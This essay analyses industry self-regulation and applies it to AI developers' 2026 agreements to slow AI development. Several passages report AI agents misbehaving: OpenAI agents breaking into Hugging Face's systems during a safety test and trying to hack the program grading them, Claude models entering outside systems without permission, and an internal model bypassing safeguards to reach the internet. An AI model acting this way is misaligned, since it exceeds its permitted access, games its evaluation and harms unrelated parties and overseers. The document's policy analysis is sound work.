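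Rees (1997), in *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry*, treats Responsible Care as the leading example of environmental regulation by an industry association. He uses "communitarian regulation" to mean that an industry's members hold one another to shared principles, which he calls an industrial morality. This is close to what Durkheim wanted from occupational groups. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where executives of leading companies could identify the laggards and press them to improve. If this peer pressure worked, members should have cut pollution faster than other chemical companies.

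King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested this with the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and these members owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and tracked how far each one was above or below that figure.

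Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period, membership made no significant difference. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the code existed.

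King and Lenox conclude that some companies used the code to hide their carelessness. Once every member could display the same commitment, outsiders found it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, and careless companies had the most to gain from joining. AI developers' safety frameworks could have the same effect, since xAI published one and still ranked near the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's index.

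In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out weaknesses in the study. Few plants changed their membership status, so the stricter method had few cases to compare. The output data were also unreliable, because a plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. And companies that expect trouble reducing pollution may join to get help, which would make the code look less effective than it was.

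Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this last problem by using information about a company's other plants. If local politicians press a company to clean up its New Jersey plant, the company has more reason to join Responsible Care, but the pressure does not directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. Changes at the Louisiana plant are therefore better evidence of what membership does. The method fails if the company carries cleaner techniques from one plant to the other. In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Their earlier version had found no effect on average and increases of 7–9% in some calculations, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Neither version found that the code made members' plants cleaner on average.

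The results for accidents are much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, but even that implies savings of $180 million a year.

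The same code reduced accidents but not pollution, probably because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less notice. Companies also had more reason to press one another about accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its programme. The later decline could mean that the code reassured people, whether or not it made plants safer, but the finding does show that companies had a stake in preventing one another's accidents.

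From 2005 the American Chemistry Council required members of its Responsible Care program to obtain certification from outside auditors. This should have made it harder for members to hide poor performance behind the code, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents either. The code may already have prevented the easiest accidents, leaving certification little to add, but that would not explain the result for emissions.

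This may be because the auditors certified that a company had a suitable management system, not that it had reached a particular level of emissions. Companies also usually choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed this arrangement. A central fund paid environmental auditors, plants could no longer choose them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. An outside audit of an AI developer's safety framework may likewise achieve little if the auditor only confirms that the framework exists and the developer can replace the auditor the next year.

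### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. President Carter's commission on the accident recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards, and by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees presents the following years as a surprising success for self-regulation, and calls one chapter "Industrial Morality". As the book's title suggests, each utility's future depended on how the others ran their reactors.

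INPO inspects each American nuclear plant about every two years. In 2010 an inspection team had around 20 people, of whom a third were permanent staff and a third were on long-term loan from the industry. The rest came from other utilities for that inspection only, and took what they had learned back with them. The team spent two weeks at the plant, which INPO graded from 1 (the best) to 5.

INPO keeps its grades secret from the public, but once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reveals every plant's grade. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance is mandatory and that the heads of poorly performing plants must answer to their peers. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with the top grade. The meeting fulfils all of Collins's conditions for a successful ritual,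 since it is closed to outsiders and has a single subject and a shared mood. Unlike participants in an AI summit, the executives also receive verdicts based on evidence they did not supply themselves.

Besides bringing shame, a poor INPO grade raises a plant's insurance premium, because the utilities insure their plants through a mutual company that sees the grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and by 2010 none had tried. INPO could also report serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Rees's "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which is the federal agency that licenses reactors.

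The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut plants down. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. They inspected the plant again, met the owners and wrote increasingly critical letters, but got no satisfactory response. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down. When the owners submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years while the plant was earning money, but it succeeded once the government had closed the plant and the owners needed their peers' approval to reopen it.

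INPO's head told a government commission in 2010 that nearly every measure of safety had improved, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its former level. Reactors also produced 91% of their maximum power, up from 63% in the 1980s. But every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Tighter government rules after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience may also have contributed to the improvement.

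Critics doubted that the government was much of a threat. The watchdog group POGO quotes a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who in 1985 accused his colleagues of being openly hostile to their own mission, and cites an official estimate of even odds of another severe accident within twenty years. No American reactor melted down in that time, and the industry became much safer, but it was still not reliably safe. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

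The most important difference from AI is that nuclear utilities seldom competed for customers. Most were regional monopolies that could recover the cost of safety work through prices approved by their regulators. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers could not move to a rival that had skipped the repairs. Safety and profit were also unusually well aligned, because a well-maintained reactor runs for more of the year. In terms of the earlier worked example, utilities gained little from skimping on safety and faced a large penalty for it.

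Some evidence suggests that the lack of competition mattered less than this implies. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and nearly half the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. Catherine Hausman reported in 2014 that safety at these plants had not deteriorated and had improved on some measures. But INPO and the regulator were well established by then, and a reactor owner still could not win a rival's customers by releasing a product sooner.

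### Whether anyone can install a safety culture

INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) includes the principle that everyone in the industry should recognise nuclear technology as different from any other. For an industrial manual, this comes close to setting something apart in Durkheim's sense. AI companies might not acquire a similar culture just by adopting a similar document.

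Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture "like an operating system to be installed". They argue that a culture instead develops from an organisation's history and its distribution of power. It affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but does not by itself make those actions happen. For example, a culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

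In experiments where one member of a team plays devil's advocate, the dissent has little effect if the others know it is only an exercise. A company's official critic may also give only the appearance of scrutiny if they lack independence or influence. Kroll and colleagues see the same danger in AI companies that reward staff for releases and growth while giving safety reviewers no veto.

Evidence from the nuclear industry suggests that a safety culture does not always have to grow by itself, because regulators can make companies restore one. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a frequent critic of the industry, writes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully required many plant owners to restore a positive safety culture. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where managers had retaliated against workers who raised safety concerns, the commission ordered the owner in 1996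 to bring in independent overseers. It kept the reactors shut until it was satisfied that workers could speak up.

However, the commission changed what managers at Millstone stood to lose by ignoring their workers, rather than instilling a set of beliefs. Many of the workers already cared about safety. Kroll and colleagues could accept this, since they object to treating culture as a device, not to changing the conditions in which it develops. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that many of the commission's own employees did not trust its management, so a regulator can evidently demand a better safety culture than its own if it has the power to close the plant.

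The practical conclusion for AI developers is to start by establishing authority rather than values. Kroll and colleagues stress that a concern is more likely to change the outcome if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive and does not reopen the question each time. Such an agreement is effectively a sacred rule in Durkheim's sense. A company could adopt one by giving its safety reviewers a veto that the chief executive cannot overrule, though someone outside would have to stop the company from withdrawing it later.

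### Diamond dealers

Diamond dealers come closer than any other group here to Durkheim's idea of a Church, because many of them have shared a religious community. Jewish merchants have been prominent in the trade since the late fifteenth century, when refugees from the Spanish Inquisition built up a diamond market in Amsterdam. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Two dealers made a binding contract by shaking hands and saying *mazel u'broche* ("luck and blessing").

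Members had to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators. A member who went to court instead faced a fine or expulsion, and the court would refuse to hear the case because he had agreed to arbitration. The club kept judgments secret as long as the loser paid promptly. Expulsion was a serious threat, since about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a member's hands. An expelled dealer could not easily start again abroad, because the world's twenty diamond exchanges had agreed to enforce one another's judgments.

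The club also resembled a guild in how it admitted people. It displayed an applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object, then put him on probation for two years. It had easier rules for members' sons and daughters, and it admitted widows automatically, without the usual fee.

Bernstein attributes the diamond trade's system of norms and private arbitration mainly to self-interest. She thought the trade was moving from trust based on repeated dealings within a close ethnic group to trust based on rapid information about everyone's reputation. She concludes that an industry's norms replace the law only where members find that following them serves their own interests. Dealers had good reason to prefer private arbitration even if they did not share a faith, because it was faster than a court and its judges understood diamonds.

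Richman, in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, gives the community a larger role. Dealers often sell on credit, and diamonds are small, valuable and almost untraceable. A buyer who doesn't want to pay can take them to another country, beyond the reach of the courts in the seller's country. Richman argues that dealers therefore had to rely on a penalty that would still affect a cheat at home. A dealer who depends on his community for family life, worship and reputation has far more to lose than membership of a club.

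Richman's own evidence suggests that no particular faith is necessary. From the 1980s, Jains from the Indian town of Palanpur entered the diamond trade through their own family networks, and India now polishes nine out of ten diamonds. Jains and Jews hold very different things sacred, but both had close communities that could punish a dishonest member. Religion probably matters here more because it makes exclusion painful and gossip accurate than because of what it teaches about contracts. This fits Durkheim's view that a religion's power comes from its community, but repeated dealing explains much of the same behaviour without his theory.

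The system has also weakened. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* describes eroding trust among merchants and a corresponding loss of confidence in the industry's arbitration. Richman had earlier warned that globalisation would severely test the ethnic networks, because personal ties limit how large a trading network can grow.

Even at its best, the diamond dealers' system protected them from one another and did little for anyone else. In the 1990s, rebel armies in Africa paid for their wars partly with diamonds, and the New York dealers' system did not keep those stones off the market. Governments had to create a certification scheme, the Kimberley Process, in 2003. A cheated dealer knows who did it and complains, whereas the people an AI model might harm are mostly outside the industry and have no seat on its tribunals.

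### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American stockbrokers and requires them to share only a rulebook. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. With few exceptions, a firm that wants to sell securities to the public has to join. FINRA examines and fines its members, bars individuals from the industry and expels firms. An expelled firm cannot simply carry on without membership, as a chemical company could after leaving its trade association.

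FINRA's power comes from the government, and courts have limited how far it can act alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court prevented it from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body might put a company out of business without a public official's agreement.

One danger is that the industry will control its own regulator. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, FINRA addresses this by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board. Critics still worry that the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time, and that these conflicts shift the board's priorities.

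FINRA's results are mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record tended to work at particular firms, where misconduct presumably shocked their colleagues less. Nobody can say how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, because membership is compulsory and there are no outsiders to compare them with. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, and AI developers have no comparable public record.

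### What the successes had in common

| Case | What members shared | Who could punish | Who stood behind the punishment | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | A bad reputation and a code of practices | A trade association that had expelled nobody by 2000 | Nobody | Probably fewer accidents; no faster fall in pollution |
| INPO | Similar reactors and the fear of another accident | Fellow chief executives | A federal regulator and a mutual insurer | Large improvements, with no comparison group |
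| Diamond Dealers Club | Religious and family ties, and repeated dealings | The club and the wider community | Foreign exchanges, and courts that respected arbitration | Long survival, followed by loss of trust |
| FINRA | A rulebook | FINRA itself | A federal regulator and compulsory membership | Mixed, with no comparison group |

INPO, the diamond club and FINRA could all threaten a member with the loss of something it needed to stay in business, while the chemical association could not, or at least did not. The association's members shared an industrial morality on paper and met constantly, so it had more of the features of Durkheim's moral community than FINRA does, but it could not show that they polluted less as a result. Four industries are too few to establish a general rule, and scholars chose to study these four because they were interesting.

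Andrew King reaches a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He writes that effective programmes rely on outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, check compliance impartially, and give members a forum for changing the rules. The research on certification suggests that impartial checks achieve little without discipline. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care for Australia's Criminology Research Council, adds that most firms may comply voluntarily only if somebody compels the few that would otherwise take advantage of them. One would expect this in an assurance game.

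For a shared safety code to work, an industry seems to need either members who gain little by cheating, as in nuclear power, or a penalty that no member can escape by leaving. It does not appear to need a shared faith or an absence of competition, since stockbrokers have no shared faith and compete fiercely under rules that bind them all.

Frontier developers share some advantages with the nuclear utilities. They are few, they use similar methods, and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. They also have a forum for discussing common rules. To their credit, they introduced safety frameworks before any accident on the scale of Bhopal or Three Mile Island. Without such an accident, however, they have not yet felt the fear that made utilities accept inspectors from other companies.

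AI developers lack most of the other conditions. A utility could let a competitor's engineer walk around its plant because it had few secrets, whereas an engineer on loan from OpenAI could learn things at Anthropic that are worth billions of dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that outside evaluators see models at each company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. It adds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. INPO could count automatic shutdowns, but an AI developer and its critics may disagree about whether a test result is alarming.

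Developers also have no common insurer that could raise their costs, and no professional body that could keep them out of the market. The American government showed in June 2026 that it can restrict a model, but AI developers have no agreed standard for a government to back. In the nuclear industry, INPO's inspectors and the regulator were enforcing broadly the same standards. Proposals for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA are attempts to supply such a standard. Until something like it exists, developers are in roughly the position of the chemical companies in 1990, with a code, a damaged reputation and strong competition.

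Chemical companies' voluntary norms probably prevented accidents, so similar norms may well help AI developers reduce incidents that embarrass them and damage their business, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. But the chemical companies that adopted the norms did not cut routine pollution any faster than outsiders did. The AI equivalent of routine pollution would be a gradual shortening of safety tests, which saves each company time and may never cause an incident that anyone can trace back to the shorter tests.

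## The agreement to slow AI development, September to December 2026

The chemical and nuclear industries adopted their shared codes after accidents that frightened the public. AI developers had a much smaller accident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. It injured nobody and did little damage. By mid-September, however, leaders of four rival companies had said that AI development should slow down. Their conduct since then is a better test of Durkheim's theory than their written frameworks, because companies give up more by slowing down than by publishing a policy.

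### What prompted it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

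His other reason was the intrusion into Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked computers unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

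OpenAI's rivals had similar failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed a testing incident. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before the intrusion.

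The companies were also under political pressure. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days before the essay appeared, and the midterm elections were about seven weeks away. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Even an executive who feared only the next Congress would have had good reason to speak up that week, so the timing is weak evidence of the executives' motives.

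### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei's essay came out at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk responded within about an hour, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

Amodei had proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not anyone else did. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

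The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would examine both a company's finished products and how it trains its models, and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without them, no company could check whether a rival was slowing down.

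He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so he thought studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. If slowing down gave them another year or two, he argued, they could greatly reduce the danger.

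Musk's endorsement was the most surprising, because he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, but it was also the least detailed, consisting of the words "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and later called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working out.

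The agreement lacked almost everything that would make it enforceable. The four men did not set a speed, a date, or a level of capability at which a company would have to wait. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so a company could keep building new models and still claim to be pacing itself.

He also argued that the slowdown had a limit, because Chinese projects would overtake American companies if they gave up more time than their lead over China. Restraint therefore depends on an estimate of the lead, which the companies can make for themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also pointed out that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. But that is a calculation of gains and losses, and a company that accepts it today could reject it after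 a strong Chinese release.

The endorsements could still have had some effect. If the race is an assurance game, it helped for each of these leaders to know that the others had publicly accepted the idea. But a company that intended to keep racing could have posted the same words, because they didn't commit it to anything. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made much the same point that night when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that failing to do so would expose the exercise as "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

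### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' first joint project after the essay was a standards body rather than a slowdown. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea predated the essay. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces it to 14 July, when Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator.

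The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported, on 24 September, that the three companies were going ahead with their safety group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

According to 李's summary of the plan in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. It would also work out what each company's existing voluntary promises require in practice, making it the agreed judge that OpenAI and its critics lacked.

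The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

Meta and many open-source developers would fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the authority could include them once their models reached a threshold it would set. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but his company is not a founder either. Some people in the industry worry that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers, who might have little say in the standards. Durkheim intended an occupational group to include everyone in its industry, whereas three leading companies are designing this one and will help decide who else must obey it.

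The people being considered as its scientific advisers are closer to Durkheim's idea. They include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Commerce Department's center who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both belong to the research community where many of the industry's ideas about safety began. However, Christiano's board seat would make it harder to present him as independent. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

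Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had specified the authority's enforcement powers. Under the plan as of late September, it would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and the backing of a federal agency, so a member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. It would then resemble the chemical industry's association more than FINRA.

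The founders originally wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry first.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump met the leaders of the main American AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that the document Trump published is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Amodei, who signed it, also uses that name, so it is the better one. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative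 Solution*. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

Under the accord, each developer should have four layers of control. It should monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

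The board committee could be useful, because executives who overruled their safety staff would find it harder to hide this from directors who hear directly from the auditors. But none of the four layers limits the speed of AI development, so a company could comply fully while speeding up. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

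The accord also created no legal requirements, and nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Zuckerberg said it was a start and not the only thing the companies would do. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the harm.

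Durkheim would have understood the phrase "morally binding" literally. He distinguished moral rules from legal ones by how people respond to a breach. Officials punish someone who breaks a law, whereas anyone in the community may punish a moral fault by showing disapproval. A moral rule therefore depends on the community, rather than a court, to condemn offenders. Trump could declare the accord morally binding, but it would become so only if the other signatories treated a company that neglected its audits as having wronged them.

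Under the accord, six American companies would police themselves, but governments elsewhere had already asked for more. On 22 September, a week before the accord, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. OpenAI had asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, and Bill Gates had said that self-regulation was not enough.

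### What the companies did

According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. This was the only step it had promised to take alone, and it exposes the company to some embarrassment because the evaluators are supposed to report incidents.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was going further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company postponed pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei stressed that no incident had forced the decision.

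Anthropic's decision is the clearest case so far of a developer choosing to slow down. It is hard to say how much the company gave up, because that depends on when the training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic can also keep improving and selling its existing models, and it announced the decision from a strong position, since Lotz places it at the forefront of AI development.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. If it trained such a model every 60 days, each one would be unavailable for this research for nearly a quarter of the time before its successor arrived. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the loss of speed would be smaller than that. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit.

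OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. Lotz bases this on a statement on OpenAI's website. Altman also told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down. The training delay was a response to a failure in OpenAI's own systems, so the company might well have ordered it even if Amodei had never published his essay.

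Both delays concerned training, and Amodei's version of pacing does not forbid releases. The Information also reported that Google was close to releasing its flagship model, Gemini 4. Google had probably done much of the work on it before September. Still, Google was preparing to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for customers while planning a standards body with them.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (5 November 2026) reports a finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. The finding is awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for restraint. But a comparison with the previous year cannot show whether Anthropic's pace changed after 12 September, and the report appeared more than three weeks before Amodei announced the delay. Repeating the measurement in spring 2027 would be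 more informative.

It would also require agreement on what to measure. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now share data on how fast their models are improving, but disagree about how to measure the improvement and when it should make them slow down. Sharing the data helps, because a company that can see its rival's progress has less reason to fear a secret lead. The disagreement matters because different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to slow down. Suppose one company measured the length of the tasks its models could complete, and another measured how much faster its own researchers worked. If both had models that were very good at long office tasks but poor at research, only the first company might have to slow down. Each company would also be tempted to prefer the measure that made its progress look slower.

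### Judging the episode by the four predictions

Durkheim's theory predicts that members of a moral community will refuse to trade away its rules. The companies have not yet agreed on a rule about speed that would test this prediction. Amodei defends pacing by its results, which makes it a useful maxim in Durkheim's sense. In his first essay, he argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He comes closest to an absolute rule in his second essay, where he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not make this depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic would decide for itself whether the condition was met.

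The theory predicts shared ideas as well as shared words. "Pacing" has spread quickly since the employees' letter of July, but the leaders do not all mean the same thing by it. Amodei wants to limit how fast AI improves. In their own essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence should exceed that of humans. A developer could improve its AI slowly and still eventually pass such a ceiling, or improve it quickly and stop just below. A law could include both limits, but they reflect different ideas of the danger.

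People inside Anthropic disagree too. Lotz cites a report by a colleague at Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei disputes the report and rejects the idea. People who disagreed about this would be slowing down for different purposes, even if they agreed on the speed.

Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that people might judge AI companies as they judge airlines, which succeed by being on time and not crashing. If the industry defined success that way, its members would not have to sacrifice success for safety. Anthropic's talk of a $30 trillion market suggests that sales still matter a great deal.

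The endorsements of 12 September met hardly any of Collins's conditions for a successful ritual, because the four men posted messages from different places over the course of a day, in front of the whole public. The White House meeting came much closer, because the leaders sat around one table with a common purpose. Huang said afterwards that developers were "moving together as one", which is how Durkheim would expect people to talk after a successful ceremony. But the mood they shared was confidence in American technology, and even Amodei said that everyone needed to work together to "win safely". If the meeting strengthened any commitment, it was probably to winning at least as much as to safety. The regular meetings that the companies promised could do more for safety, particularly if the companies used them to discuss accidents instead of opportunities.

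Durkheim also expected a community to punish breaches, and the AI companies have done very little of this. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, it was outsiders to the industry, a legal group and a law firm, who sought punishment by bringing a class action against OpenAI in a California court. Amodei declined to treat the intrusion as one company's failure. That was generous and perhaps wise, since rivals who expect condemnation may hide their accidents, but it also means we cannot learn from the affair whether developers would penalise one of their own. The public statement against Anthropic in November also came mostly from outsiders. The leaders never defined "slow", so nobody could have shown that a company had broken its word by going too fast.

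### Three ways to read it

On the most hopeful reading, a moral community is beginning to form. Rivals who had feuded for years endorsed a competitor's essay within hours. Amodei asked every company to act as if OpenAI's accident had been its own, and Anthropic let outsiders in and delayed its training though no incident had forced it to. Durkheim thought that rules grow out of repeated dealings, so three months is too soon to expect a finished code. But most of this evidence comes from one company, and some of it comes from essays by a single person.

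Sacks charged that the companies wanted regulation that would suit them. Berkowitz raises the related possibility that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way "to avoid a crackdown that's not on its terms". The election explains the timing well, and a standards authority run by three leading companies could burden their competitors. The signatories of the White House accord could point to it when people asked for binding rules.

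Some of the evidence counts against this reading. The founders of the standards authority first sought federal involvement, which Meta and Nvidia resisted. Amodei's second essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improving AI. He also argues that complying with such a law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes, which is an odd request if the aim is to escape responsibility. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than this, so its lobbying deserves more attention than its essays. Anthropic has partly met Sacks's own test, because it delayed its training without waiting for the government.

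The third reading, which fits the evidence best, is that the leaders share a fear but do not feel obliged to one another. They may sincerely believe that an uncontrolled race could end in disaster, and so want everyone to slow down, while each remains unwilling to fall far behind. This explains why they agreed readily on the direction but little on the terms, and why they want to verify one another's conduct. It also explains why fewer companies joined as the commitments became more demanding. Six signed an accord with no limit on speed, three are founding the standards authority, and two have reported delaying their training.

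Fear alone does not easily explain Anthropic's delay, since a company that was only afraid of the race would probably wait for its rivals to move first. Its lead may have made it easier to delay, or its staff may feel an obligation that other companies' staff do not. Different employees may also have had different motives. A researcher who helped plan the delay might have regarded it as a duty, while a colleague in the policy department valued it for its effect on Congress.

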